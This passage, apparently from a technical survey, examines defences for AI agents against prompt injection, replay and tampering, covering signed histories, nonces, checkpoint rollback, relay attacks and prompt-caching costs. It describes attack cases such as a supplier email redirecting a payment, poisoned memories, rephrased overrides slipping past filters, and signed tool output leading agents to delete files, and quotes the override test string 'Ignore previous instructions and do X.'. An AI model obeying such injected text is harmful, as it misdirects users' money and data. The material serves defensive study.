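CaMeL builds the restriction into the agent's design. According to Leong, it separates the agent's program from the data it processes, and checks each tool call against a policy. Text in an email can then supply a value but cannot add a step. In turn 3, the plan would be to find the invoice details and make the payment, and the supplier's instruction could not change that plan. The account number would still come from his email, so the result would depend on whether the policy allowed payments to an account from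 that source. Choi and colleagues pointed out that designs in which a second model reads the email share this weakness.

Such designs may also suit long conversations less well than single requests. Kim and colleagues did not test CaMeL on DoomArena because they considered it inapplicable to a conversational setting. In their DoomArena tests, the attacker reads the conversation between a shop's agent and its customer and adapts the text in the product catalogue to it. Without a defence, 88.9 per cent of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.7 per cent, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 73.6 to 71.0 per cent.

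### How much agents still need old results

Turn isolation removes useful text along with any payload, so how much it harms the agent's performance depends on how often the agent needs an old result again. Research on saving tokens provides some evidence. In *SWE-Pruner Pro*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that read each tool result in full only once, when choosing the next action. A shortened copy then replaces the full text in all later steps, so the full text disappears much earlier than it would under turn isolation.

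A small classifier decides which lines of a tool result to keep. It uses the numerical representations that the agent's model produced while reading the result, so it needs no extra model call. The classifier learned from examples that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had labelled line by line, keeping about 30 per cent of the lines on average.

The table compares agents that received full tool results with agents that received shortened ones. A language model graded the answers on the two SWE-QA benchmarks, which contain questions about software projects, from 1 to 10. Oolong tests whether the agent can combine information from long texts, and its scores are percentages.

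| Model | Benchmark | Score with full results | Score with shortened results | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-QA | 7.71 | 7.73 | −34.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-QA-Pro | 7.60 | 7.84 | −39.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Oolong | 81.7 | 80.3 | −13.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-QA | 8.02 | 7.98 | −6.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-QA-Pro | 7.97 | 7.86 | −22.6% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Oolong | 92.4 | 94.6 | −30.1% |

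Shortening the tool results barely changed the scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, MiMo-V2-Flash solved 3.8 per cent more problems with shortened results. These agents did not need most of a tool result after they had acted on it.

How the lines were chosen mattered, however. When Wang and colleagues used the agent's own model to choose them instead, scores on the SWE-QA benchmarks fell by 0.27 to 0.68 points. A general text compressor, LLMLingua2, lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on Oolong by 7.1 points and more than doubled its token use. Dropping every line could harm performance more than dropping the 70 per cent that seem least useful, unless the agent can fetch a result again.

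SWE-Pruner Pro is designed to save tokens and would be a poor security filter, because it keeps the lines that look relevant to the task. An instruction about where to pay an invoice may look very relevant to an agent handling that invoice. The benchmarks are also easier in one respect than the supplier's case. A coding agent repairing a known fault can judge which lines matter as it reads them. In the supplier's case, the user asked only for a summary in turn 1, so neither the agent nor a pruner could predict that the invoice number would matter two turns later.

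## Tests of signed histories, counters and single-use tokens

Unlike a language model, ordinary code can compare nonces exactly and keep a list of those it has accepted. It can also compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if the message changes. These checks run outside the model and don't have to change the rendered transcript.

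### What a tag has to cover

A valid tag proves that a key holder once produced the tagged data, but it proves nothing about anything the tag doesn't cover. Message 4 in the running example, the tool result with the supplier's email, shows what a tag on a stored message needs.

If a message's tag covers only its content, an attacker who can write to the transcript store can copy the message into another user's session, where it passes the check. Including the session identifier in the tag prevents this, but the attacker can still move a message within its own session. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the same supplier twice in one conversation, and the second payment fails. An attacker could replace the second result with the first receipt, and the agent would report a payment that never happened. The tag must also cover the message's position and the identifier of the tool call it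 answers to prevent this.

Even then, an attacker can restore the whole transcript as it stood at the end of turn 2. Every message is genuine and in its proper place, so every tag is valid. The application can detect this only if it keeps some record of the latest state where the attacker cannot write. One way is to link the tags in a chain:

*t*ᵢ = HMAC(*key*; *session*, *i*, *role*, *call ID*, hash of *content*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₋₁).

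Each tag covers the previous one, so the latest tag stands for the whole history, and the application stores that tag separately.

Because the formula uses a hash of the content, it also works with turn isolation. The application can delete the text of the email after turn 1, keep its hash, and still verify the later tags. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses a similar method in the audit log of an authorisation gateway, a program that decides whether a tool call may run. When someone asks to have their data erased, the gateway clears the encrypted text but keeps the log entry, so the hash chain stays intact.

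A stored history needs different freshness checks from an approval because the application legitimately presents the same messages repeatedly. Message 4, for example, appears in five of the six model calls. A rule that accepted each message only once would reject the transcript the second time the application rendered it, and a five-minute time limit would reject the email if the user took a long break. Single-use nonces and time limits therefore suit approvals, tokens and the first arrival of a message, while a stored history needs positions and a record of the latest state.

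### Genuine messages in the wrong place

Published constructions differ in how much of this they cover. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, protects a memory store that an agent keeps across sessions. A server tags each new memory as

*τ* = HMAC(*key*; *content* ‖ *session ID* ‖ *timestamp*),

where ‖ means joining the parts. When the agent searches its memory, the server admits only entries with valid tags. This reduced the success rate of attacks with untagged entries from 93–100 per cent to zero. But the check tests only whether the tag is valid. It does not compare the session with the current one, since memories are meant for later sessions, and it has no counter or list of used entries. A copy of a genuine entry passes.

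Copies could weaken SMSR's second component, which limits the influence of malicious entries that have valid tags. It retrieves the *m* memories closest to the query and runs the model *n* times, each time with *k* of them drawn at random. A judge classifies the answers, and the majority verdict decides which answer to return. If *t* of the *m* memories are malicious, one draw avoids them all with probability

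*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which the attacker wins whenever most of the draws contain a malicious memory. With *m* = 20 and *k* = *n* = 5, the limit is 10.4 per cent for one malicious memory, and the measured rate was 8.0 per cent. If an attacker added two copies of that memory, the same formula would give 68 per cent. Sharma considers one attacker who can insert entries without the key and another who can get a false memory signed by using the agent normally. Making copies of a signed memory would take both abilities. Sharma did not test three malicious entries in a store of this size, and a filter for duplicates would stop exact copies.

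Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), describes AttestMCP, a system that protects calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. AttestMCP allows only calls that appear in a table for the session and protects each packet with an HMAC, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. A tag over the session, tool and arguments alone can't catch a repeated call, because two identical payment requests have the same tag. Maloyan lists replay protection as a separate mechanism. The thesis reports that average attack success over 847 scenarios fell from 53.7 to 12.4 per cent with all its defences for tool-using agents combined, so the share due to replay protection is unknown.

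Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, signs the user's messages rather than the tool results. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the content, a random nonce and a timestamp. The gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is outside the allowed window (300 seconds by default), its signature is wrong, or its nonce has appeared before. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified user message.

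This stops a captured message from working twice or in another session, but none of the five fields records the message's place in the conversation. If the user wrote "pay the invoice" and then "wait, don't pay yet", someone who held back both messages could deliver them in the opposite order within the 300 seconds. A sequence number would prevent this. The nonce also doesn't limit how often the agent acts on one message. Answering a message may take several tool calls, so two identical payments could both carry the same valid identifier. The gateway's limit on calls per tool might stop the second.

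*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes two versions of a program that checks memory records before the model receives them. In the first, a tag covers the content, the writer's identifier and a counter, and the program rejects a record whose counter is not the expected one. The second, which Leong used for the main tests, has no counter. Its tag covers the record's key, value, source and timestamp, and the hash of the previous record. This version also keeps a list of used records and checks the hash chain over the whole store.

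The table compares what the designs do with genuine, correctly tagged messages. These results follow from the published descriptions, not from tests.

| Construction | Copied to another session | Moved or repeated within the session |
|---|---|---|
| SMSR (Sharma) | Accepted | Accepted |
| AttestMCP (Maloyan) | Accepted only if that session's table allows the call | Depends on the separate replay check |
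| Counter version (Leong) | Rejected if the sessions share the counter | Rejected |
| Hash-chain version (Leong) | Rejected | Rejected |
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Rejected | A repeat is rejected; late or reordered delivery within 300 seconds is accepted |

### What the replay tests covered

Leong tested single-use approval tokens, each tied to a nonce and a hash of the tool's arguments. As soon as the model had used a token, Leong resubmitted it to the same issuer. The issuer rejected all 452 resubmissions.

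Looking up a nonce in a list should give the same answer every time, so 452 trials show little more than a handful would. All of them also ran within one process, where the list of used nonces could not get lost, so they don't show what happens after a restart or when two servers keep separate lists. Simultaneous requests are another risk, because two servers might both find the nonce unused and accept it. Kodathala's gateway avoids this with a shared store that checks and records a nonce in one indivisible operation. Leong tested simultaneous replay only on the token component, not on the complete system.

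A larger test of the hash-chain version ran 1,350 trials on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the program received a record it was supposed to reject because it had a forged tag, altered content, an expired timestamp, a used nonce or no tag. It rejected all 750 before calling the model. Leong describes this as a test that the code works correctly, not as an estimate of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

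An earlier round of the same test also produced 750 rejections, but its log showed that the program had rejected the 300 replayed records because their MACs were invalid. Leong therefore learned nothing from those rejections about the checks for age and used nonces. In the later round, each record failed the check it was meant to test. A correct rejection is weak evidence that the intended check works unless the log also records the reason.

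Leong's other tests found a flaw in the age check. The program subtracted a record's timestamp from the current time and accepted any result below 300 seconds. A record dated 600 seconds in the future had an age of −600, so it passed, and it would have stayed valid for 15 minutes instead of five. The program now rejects ages below −5 seconds. An attacker would have needed the signing key, or help from someone who had it, to exploit the flaw. Leong describes a set of 473 attacks, but only 33 tested the checks, including five on replay and timing. The program counted the other 440 as blocked by design, without running them.

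### A signature that survives reformatting

A program may rewrite a message without changing its meaning. For example, `{"amount": 500, "to": "A"}` and `{"to":"A","amount":500}` encode the same JSON object in different bytes, so their hashes differ. The signer and the verifier therefore need a canonical form, one agreed way of writing the message. Kodathala's gateway sorts the fields by name and removes the spaces before it computes the signature.

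*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed a canonical form because of relays. These services forward an agent's requests to a model provider, and people use them to save money or get around regional restrictions. A relay decrypts each message and encrypts it again, so it can change a tool call on its way back from the model. In repairs to the Django web framework, a relay that did this defeated a hidden security test in 69.0 per cent of cases while the public tests still passed.

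Their defence, sign-c, requires the provider's cooperation. It works in four steps:

1. The provider extracts the fields that determine what the agent will do, such as the tool's name and arguments.
2. It writes them in canonical form and signs the result.
3. The relay forwards the response and may reformat it.
4. A small program on the user's machine puts the received fields into the same canonical form and checks the signature before the agent acts.

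Signing the full response would have caused false alarms, because honest relays also rewrite JSON. An attacker might remove the signature, so the user's program records which routes should have one and reports an error if it is missing. The program also signs outgoing requests. On a widely used relay, sign-c rejected every altered response and no honest ones, and added 0.0167 per cent to the response time.

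Luo and colleagues say that about 88 per cent of mainstream agents use this kind of arrangement. Their survey found that 23 of 25 suitable applications (92 per cent) allow a custom provider or the user's own key, but this finding doesn't show how many people use a relay.

sign-c signs only the fields that the agent executes. The text for the user to read has no signature unless the optional encryption layer is on. Without that layer, a relay could change the account number in the turn 1 summary without touching a tool call. The changed summary would enter the transcript as the model's own reply, and the agent might use it in turn 3.

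A canonical form must remove harmless differences and keep all the others. If a tool call contains the recipient field twice, one program may read the first value and another the second. The verifier could then approve one recipient while the agent pays the other. Leong tried five unusual encodings, including different Unicode spellings and a different field order. None got past the check, but Leong did not search systematically for cases where two programs read the same call differently. *FlashProve-Next* uses a strict encoding for requests that records the type and length of every part, keeps the exact Unicode characters and distinguishes a missing field from an empty one, so no two different requests can produce the same bytes.

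Neither method prevents reuse by itself, since an old tool call keeps the same canonical form when replayed. The signature must also cover something that identifies the request the call answers.

*FlashProve-Next* links the turns of a conversation using nonces and state anchors, short values that each commit to the state of the conversation. The proof for each response covers one nonce from the client and one from the server, the session identifier, the anchor from the previous turn and a new anchor, from which the next turn must start. If the provider returned an old response, the client's nonce would not match. If it left out turn 2, the anchors would no longer connect.

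The new anchor depends on the response but must also be sent with it, which could make the definition circular. *FlashProve-Next* therefore divides the response into a core, which contains the answer, and an envelope, which contains the new anchor. The anchor can then depend on the core without depending on itself.

This design protects a client from a dishonest provider, but it explicitly does not establish whether a tool's output is true. Most of its overhead comes from proving that the provider ran the right model. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds on a GPU. An application that trusts its provider could use the chain without the proofs.

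### The coverage theorem and the harness

Giovanny and two other independent researchers built a test harness to compare integrity checks under the same conditions (preprint, November 2026).

Their classification of attacks, mentioned earlier, has three parts: the stored history, content from documents and tools, and the current instructions. One check guards each:

- For stored history, the system computes a hash of the history and compares it with the hash saved at the end of the previous turn.
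- For content, it compares the address, role and time of each item with a list of expected sources, and looks for forged role tags.
- For instructions, it filters text that looks like an attempt to override earlier instructions.

Their coverage theorem concerns attacks that need only one change to one of these parts. By this theorem, the history check catches every unauthorised change to the stored history, and the content check catches every item with a forged or missing record of origin. Neither check raises an alarm if its part is intact. The theorem assumes that the attacker does not have the keys and has not taken over the component that stores the hashes.

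Much of this follows from the definitions, as Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge, but the exceptions are more informative for a developer. The content check misses text that comes from a compromised source but has a valid record of origin. The supplier's email is one example, so it would pass both checks in turn 3.

The theorem's guarantee does not extend to instructions. Giovanny and colleagues argue that no check outside the model can detect every override without also flagging legitimate instructions. They argue partly that a detector cannot distinguish two differently worded prompts that have the same effect on the model. This is unconvincing, since a detector can distinguish them by their wording, and they describe the claim as informal. A simpler argument leads to much the same conclusion. The sentence "use the new account" may be legitimate from the user and malicious from someone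 else, so a detector that checks only the words will be wrong in one of the two cases.

The harness applied eight types of defence to 3,249 sessions with models from three families. Three types use cryptographic checks, four are older defences against prompt injection, and one consists of gates that filter instructions. In the table, "acceptance" is the share of attacks in which the model accepted the attacker's false premise.

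| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes to the stored history | 126 of 126 detected on each model, with no false alarms |
| Older detectors based on text patterns | 35 to 50 per cent of harmless sessions flagged |
| Refusing anything suspicious | 2.4 per cent acceptance, but 33 to 100 per cent of harmless turns lost |
| Separating instructions from data by origin | At most 1.2 per cent acceptance, with no false alarms or lost turns |
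| PoisonedRAG, a published attack with false documents | Fell from 70 to 0 per cent with all checks active |

Comparing two hashes is deterministic, so the 126 detections, like Leong's 750 rejections, confirm that the code works. The absence of false alarms depends on the application writing the history exactly the same way each time. Unless the application used a canonical form, a software update that changed the order of the JSON fields would change the hash of every stored session. An application that uses turn isolation would also have to save a new hash each time it removed a tool result.

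The gates stopped every instruction that had the usual features of an override. But when the researchers rephrased the instructions without those features, between 47.7 and 49.5 per cent succeeded, about the same as without the gates. Giovanny and colleagues added this experiment after registering their original plan and describe it as exploratory.

No check flagged composite attacks, which spread a false claim over several harmless-looking pieces. For instance, one email could mention that the supplier has changed banks, and another could list an account for future invoices. Each has a proper origin and contains no command, and the model draws the false conclusion itself. The success rate depended on the model and on how the researchers divided the claim, and it stayed below their 50 per cent threshold. They also cite Lin and colleagues, whose attacks on an agent's memory succeeded 77.1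 per cent of the time with six pieces and 43.8 per cent with two.

### Repetition after a restored checkpoint

Agent frameworks often save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state to which it can return after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action without anyone copying a message. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank carries out the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a different reference number. The bank therefore treats the request as new, and Bob receives another $500.

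Banks and other services use such numbers to recognise a repeated request, on the assumption that a program will send exactly the same request when it retries. An agent writes the request again and may word it differently. Even at the setting that should always select the most likely word, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output. Zheng and colleagues call an attack that exploits this variation a semantic rollback attack. A list of used nonces does not prevent it, because the second request has a new nonce.

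In a reproduction of the attack using Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten trials with a restored checkpoint led to a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten trials without one did. The test used a single model and artificial services, but the problem also occurs in practice. Zheng and colleagues found at least 45 reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls across 12 agent frameworks, including repeated emails and charges, though not all of the reports involved a restored checkpoint.

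For simple retries, ordinary code rather than the model could choose the reference number and save it before the checkpoint. The restored agent would then send the same number, and the bank would recognise it.

A restored checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then returns the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent has the approval token again and no memory of having used it. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted it in both trials, whereas a service that kept its own record of used tokens rejected it. That record must be outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint would erase it. A bug in HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets, similarly caused a single-use token to reappear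 after someone restored a snapshot.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and timestamps. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded answer instead of running the action again. If the meaning differs, the system would block the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that an attacker might deceive the second model.

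### Valid signatures on harmful text

All these methods establish where a message came from or whether someone has used it before, but not whether it is safe to follow. For example, the mail tool could correctly sign the result that contains the supplier's email, and the signature would also cover the payload.

Leong measured the effect in the rest of the 1,350 trials. A tool produced a correctly signed record whose text contained an instruction to delete files. When the agent had no approval token, the models tried to delete files 123 times, and the program blocked every attempt. When the agent had a token for one folder, the program blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside that folder. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a link inside the folder that led outside it, so a simple comparison of path names would have allowed them. But when the attacker's text named a target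 inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. All 11 trials without a deletion used Claude Sonnet 5, partly because an output length limit cut off many of its responses. With a higher limit, the total rose to 36 of 42.

Sharma found a similar problem with memories that the agent writes itself. The attacker only asks questions, but the agent stores a false statement as a result, and the server signs it like any other memory. SMSR reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent, presumably because of the random draws, since the false memory has a valid tag.

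aiAuthZ is more useful against the supplier because it also checks what the agent wants to do. In turn 3 the user really did ask for a payment, so the signature on that message is valid and the identity check passes. A rule about permitted recipients could still stop a transfer to an unknown account. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, while two attacks succeeded against a version of spotlighting. These results hold only for calls that go through the gateway. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway.

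The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment in the banking tests because the user had never paid that recipient before. The same rule would stop a transfer to the supplier's real new account until someone confirmed the change.

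## What running systems show about stable rendering and its cost

Boundary markers and turn isolation, unlike signature checks, change the model's input. Changing text that the provider has already processed costs money, and the amount depends on where in the transcript the change falls and how often it happens.

### How a prefix cache matches

The results a language model computes for each token depend on all the tokens before it. A provider can store these results and reuse them for a later request that begins the same way. Reuse ends at the first difference, even if everything after it is identical. If one character of message 4 has changed by turn 3, the provider must reprocess the rest of message 4 and everything after it.

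*Prompt caching*, in Anthropic's API documentation, gives the exact rules. A request consists of tool definitions, the system prompt and the messages, in that order, and changing one part also invalidates the cache for the parts after it. The developer sets up to four breakpoints, or lets the API place one on the last block. The API stores one cache entry at each breakpoint, identified by a hash of everything up to that point. On the next request, it looks for a matching entry at the breakpoint and then at up to 19 earlier positions. An entry lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, or an hour at a higher price.

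Writing text to the five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and writing to the one-hour cache costs twice the normal price. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos.

OpenAI caches input automatically, without breakpoints. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt caching*, the repeated beginning must be at least 1,024 tokens. OpenClaw's developers found that OpenAI's cache often stopped growing before the end of the history, whereas Anthropic's covered nearly all of it. Their OpenAI figures come from GPT-5.4-mini and transcripts of only about 5,000 tokens, so they may not hold for long sessions.

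### The price of redrawing markers

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions and makes 20 model calls, each of which adds a new 5,000-token tool result to the input. In total, the application sends 1,250,000 input tokens. Only 100,000 of these are new tool results, and nearly all the rest repeats earlier input.

If every stored message keeps its marker, the provider can read all the repeated text from the cache. At a tenth of the price, the total is

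1,150,000 × 0.1 + 100,000 = 215,000

full-price tokens. If the application redraws the markers for every request, only the fixed instructions stay in the cache, and the total is

200,000 × 0.1 + 1,050,000 = 1,070,000,

or five times as much. These sums leave out output, the agent's own short messages, the first write of the instructions and the surcharge for writing to the cache.

If the system prompt also includes the current value near its beginning, the instructions after it can't be read from the cache either, and almost all the input is billed at full price. The table repeats the calculation for Anthropic's three cache prices.

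| Markers | Cached input at 1/10 | Cached input at 1/20 | Cached input at 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each stored message | 215,000 | 157,500 | 128,750 |
| Redrawn for every request | 1,070,000 | 1,060,000 | 1,055,000 |
| Redrawn and named early in the system prompt | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 |

The cheaper cached input is, the more it costs to redraw the markers relative to keeping them. Redrawing costs 6.7 times as much when cached input is a twentieth of the uncached price, and 8.2 times as much when it is a fortieth. On Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens, the 20 calls would cost $0.63 with stored markers and $4.24 with redrawn ones.

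The default settings can make this worse. The API writes cache entries only at breakpoints, and automatic caching puts its breakpoint on the last block. If the markers are redrawn, no later request matches that entry, so even the unchanged instructions miss the cache. The application then pays 1.25 times the base price for all 1,250,000 tokens, which is equivalent to 1,562,500 tokens at the base price. With stored markers, the equivalent total is 251,500, including write charges. A developer who redraws markers can avoid the extra loss by putting a separate breakpoint at the end of the fixed instructions.

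A nonce that lasts for one session adds little overhead in comparison, even in the system prompt. It stops sessions from sharing the cached instructions, but the rendering stays the same within each session.

### When to drop a result

Turn isolation also changes the transcript, but it shortens the input. If the application drops a turn's tool results as soon as the turn ends, everything before the first of those results stays in the cache. The provider then reprocesses only what is left of that turn, such as the placeholders and the agent's reply.

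Suppose the 20 calls form five turns of four calls each. The table gives the total cost for different ways of handling old results.

| Treatment of old tool results | Markers | Cached input at 1/10 | Cached input at 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | Fixed | 215,000 | 128,750 |
| Drop them at the end of their turn | Fixed | 135,000 | 108,750 |
| Drop them one turn later | Fixed | 221,000 | 175,250 |
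| Drop them at the end of their turn | Redrawn for every request | 270,000 | 255,000 |

Dropping results immediately is cheapest. Leaving a 200-token placeholder for each result would add only about 6,000 to the first column. Waiting one turn removes the whole saving, because the deletion then comes before another turn's results, and the provider has to process those 20,000 tokens again at full price even though the application hasn't changed them. An application that goes back to edit turn 1 after twenty turns would lose even more.

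Isolation also makes redrawing markers cheaper, because fewer old results need them. If the system drops tool results at the end of each turn, redrawing doubles the cost at the standard cache price instead of raising it fivefold.

How much isolation saves depends on whether the agent needs an old result again. If kept tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, keeping a 5,000-token result costs as much as 500 full-price tokens per call, so fetching it again costs as much as keeping it for ten calls, before counting the extra step. At a fortieth of the price, fetching it again costs as much as keeping it for 40 calls. indepth.dev's *context assembly strategies* also notes that a cheaper run is no improvement if the agent fails the task.

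Pauses long enough for the cache to expire favour isolation, because the provider then has to process the whole transcript at full price. At the start of turn 5 in the example, the transcript is 90,000 tokens with the old results and 10,000 without them.

On some older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the API removes the thinking blocks of earlier turns when a new user message arrives, which invalidates the cache for everything after them. An application that drops tool results at the same time loses little more of the cache.

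Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes two operations that are useful comparisons. Rewinding a conversation to an earlier turn keeps the cache, because the provider has already processed the remaining prefix. Compacting the conversation into a summary starts a new cache. Isolation at the end of a turn is similar to rewinding to just before the first tool result and then adding a short record of what happened.

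A subagent that reads the email in its own context leaves the main cache intact, because its task and answer are new messages at the end of the main conversation. But the subagent has different instructions and tools, so it has to build its own cache.

### Clearing built for space and money

Several programs already remove old tool results or images automatically, but they do so to save space or money, and that aim determines when they remove them.

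Anthropic's servers can clear old tool results so that a long agent run doesn't fill the model's context window. Claude Code removes old images and PDFs when the next request would exceed a limit on their number or total size. It removes a batch of the oldest at once, so that one slow request makes room for many new images. If Claude needs a removed image, the user has to share it again.

OpenClaw has a pruning mode that removes old tool results after the cache has expired, when deleting them can't invalidate any cached content. The stated aim is to avoid writing an oversized history back into the cache after a pause. For older sessions with stored images, OpenClaw leaves the three most recent completed turns unchanged and replaces earlier images with a short piece of text.

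None of these rules reliably removes the supplier's email before turn 3. The conversation is too short to reach a size limit. If the user asks for the payment within a few minutes, the cache is still active and OpenClaw keeps the email, but after a long break the pruning may remove it. Because removal depends on how long the user waits, a developer who wants isolation for security has to tie the deletion to the end of the turn.

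### Markers and message IDs in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's developers have added random values to markers but removed changing values from the system prompt.

The function that wraps untrusted text, which also appears in OpenSkyNet, draws a new random ID every time it runs. If it ran whenever the application rebuilt the transcript, every request would contain new markers. But in OpenClaw's change to reduce replay risk, the browser, web search and web fetch tools wrap their content before returning it. The markers are therefore stored with the text, and later requests should contain them unchanged. The markers had no IDs at the time of that change. An ID drawn at the same point applies to one stored message, which is the cheap case in the example.

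The change also shows how the developers understood replay. Before it, the browser tool attached the page to its result a second time, in a separate details field without markers. The new code removes this field from the model's input and limits it to harmless facts, such as the page's address and number of elements. One test puts "Ignore previous instructions and do X." into the details field and checks that the prepared history no longer contains it. Another puts a similar phrase into a web page's heading and checks that the wrapped text still contains it. The change removes the unmarked copy but leaves the marked one in the transcript, so the supplier's email would still be a carried-over payload.

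**Changing values in the system prompt.** OpenClaw's system prompt used to include the IDs of each incoming chat message, its sender and any message it replied to. The prompt therefore changed with every message, and everything after the changed IDs missed the cache. *fix(auto-reply): restore prompt cache stability by moving per-turn ids to user context*, by anisoptera and mbelinky, moved the IDs into a block that accompanies the user's message. OpenClaw's *Changelog* lists the fix after release 2026.2.19.

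Some values that change less often caused the same trouble. They recorded whether a message was a reply, was forwarded or mentioned the agent, and how many earlier messages came with it. aidiffuser's later change, *fix(auto-reply): move volatile inbound flags out of system metadata*, moved them to the same block.

The fixes improved caching but also moved the message IDs into a block that OpenClaw treats as untrusted context because the block can also contain names chosen by other people in the chat. A test in the old code called the IDs "trusted", and the agent uses them to act on particular messages. Someone in a group chat could try to imitate the block with a false message ID.

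OpenClaw now divides its system prompt into a stable first part and a second part that may change, for example because it contains the time. When the second part changes, the first can still be read from the cache, but the conversation cannot, because on Anthropic's API the messages come after the whole system prompt. A nonce in the second part would therefore cost about as much as redrawing every marker.

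The system prompt can state that text between any two markers with matching IDs is untrusted, so it doesn't have to name the nonce. OpenClaw usually places a security notice directly before the marked text, so the rule comes with the content and stays the same.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes a filter that removes the role and turn tokens of common open-weight models from wrapped text. The filter always gives the same output for the same text, so the rendering stays stable and the cache is unaffected. It removes exact copies of the reserved tokens, but the respellings that Zhan and colleagues found would probably get through.

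OpenClaw can also give each incoming Gmail message its own session. The supplier's payload would then be absent from the input when the user asked for a payment in another session. But the agent that reads the message keeps its tools and file access, and by default it can send messages to other agents. OpenClaw therefore recommends a separate reader agent with few or no tools, which passes a summary to the main agent.

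### The LiteLLM incident

An accident in July 2026 shows how much unstable rendering cost in one case, though it did not involve nonces. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from applications to model providers and translates between their formats. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how a LiteLLM release broke caching for people who used Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models.

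On May 28, Claude Code began inserting system messages mid-conversation. Anthropic's newer models accept these messages, which leave the cache intact because they come at the end of the existing history. Older models reject them with an error. One of LiteLLM's customers avoided the error by moving all such messages into the system prompt at the front of the request, and LiteLLM included this workaround in version 1.91.0 on July 4.

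The errors stopped, but Claude Code added a new system message about once every three turns, and each one now changed the system prompt and invalidated the cache for the whole conversation after it. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent. Their teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold for the same use.

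These figures agree reasonably well with the price list. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and all other input costs 1.25 times the normal price, the average input token costs 0.215 times the normal price at a 90 per cent hit rate, 0.73 times at 45 per cent and 0.96 times at 25 per cent. Input would therefore cost 3.4 to 4.5 times as much at the two lower rates as at 90 per cent. The total bill rose less, presumably because it also included output and perhaps other requests that the fault did not affect.

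A nonce redrawn for every request would probably cost more than this fault did, because it changes the input on every call rather than once every few turns. The increase would depend on session length and the share of the input that is tool results. Customers' reports of higher spending are a rougher measure than a controlled test, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many customers were affected.

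All the requests during the incident succeeded and the answers were correct, so the fault showed only in the bill and the cache counts. LiteLLM's developers had tested the workaround with single requests, which cannot reveal a problem that appears only when a second request follows the first. A customer noticed the higher spending on July 6, and another report on July 8 led the developers to the cause. They released the fix on July 10.

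LiteLLM now has tests that fail if a system message in mid-conversation makes the session lose its cached prefix. A weekly test runs several sessions at once and compares spending, cache use, delays and errors with their usual levels. An application that adds markers or deletes tool results needs a similar test over several turns, because it may lose the cache on every call while its answers still look fine.

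The fault remains on one route, Bedrock's Converse interface, which accepts system text only at the front of a request. LiteLLM still has to move system messages there, and each one it moves invalidates the conversation's cache.

### Debugging, audits and signatures

Stable rendering is useful even where caching saves no money, because it makes faults easier to find. Anthropic offers a diagnostic tool that compares consecutive requests and reports where they first differ. If the markers change on every request, the first difference is always a marker, and a real fault further on is harder to find. Some of these faults are easy to miss. For example, Anthropic warns that some languages, such as Swift and Go, may write the fields of a tool call in a different order each time, which breaks the cache. OpenClaw sorts its list of external tools by name for a similar reason.

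An investigator may also need to know exactly what the model read before it filled in the supplier's account number. With stored markers, the application can rebuild that input from the transcript if it has the same program version and system prompt. With redrawn markers, it also needs a record of the values used in that call. Turn isolation requires a full log outside the transcript and a record of when each result was removed, or the investigator can't tell which calls contained the email.

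OpenClaw can keep such a record. Its cache trace saves copies of the input at several stages and by default includes the full text of the messages. Any payload in those messages is therefore also in the log, and it reaches the model again if an agent later reads the file.

When a user resumes an old conversation after an update, Claude Code normally keeps the original system prompt and switches to the new one only after compaction. This keeps the prompt consistent with the earlier history, but a new security rule in the updated prompt would not apply until then.

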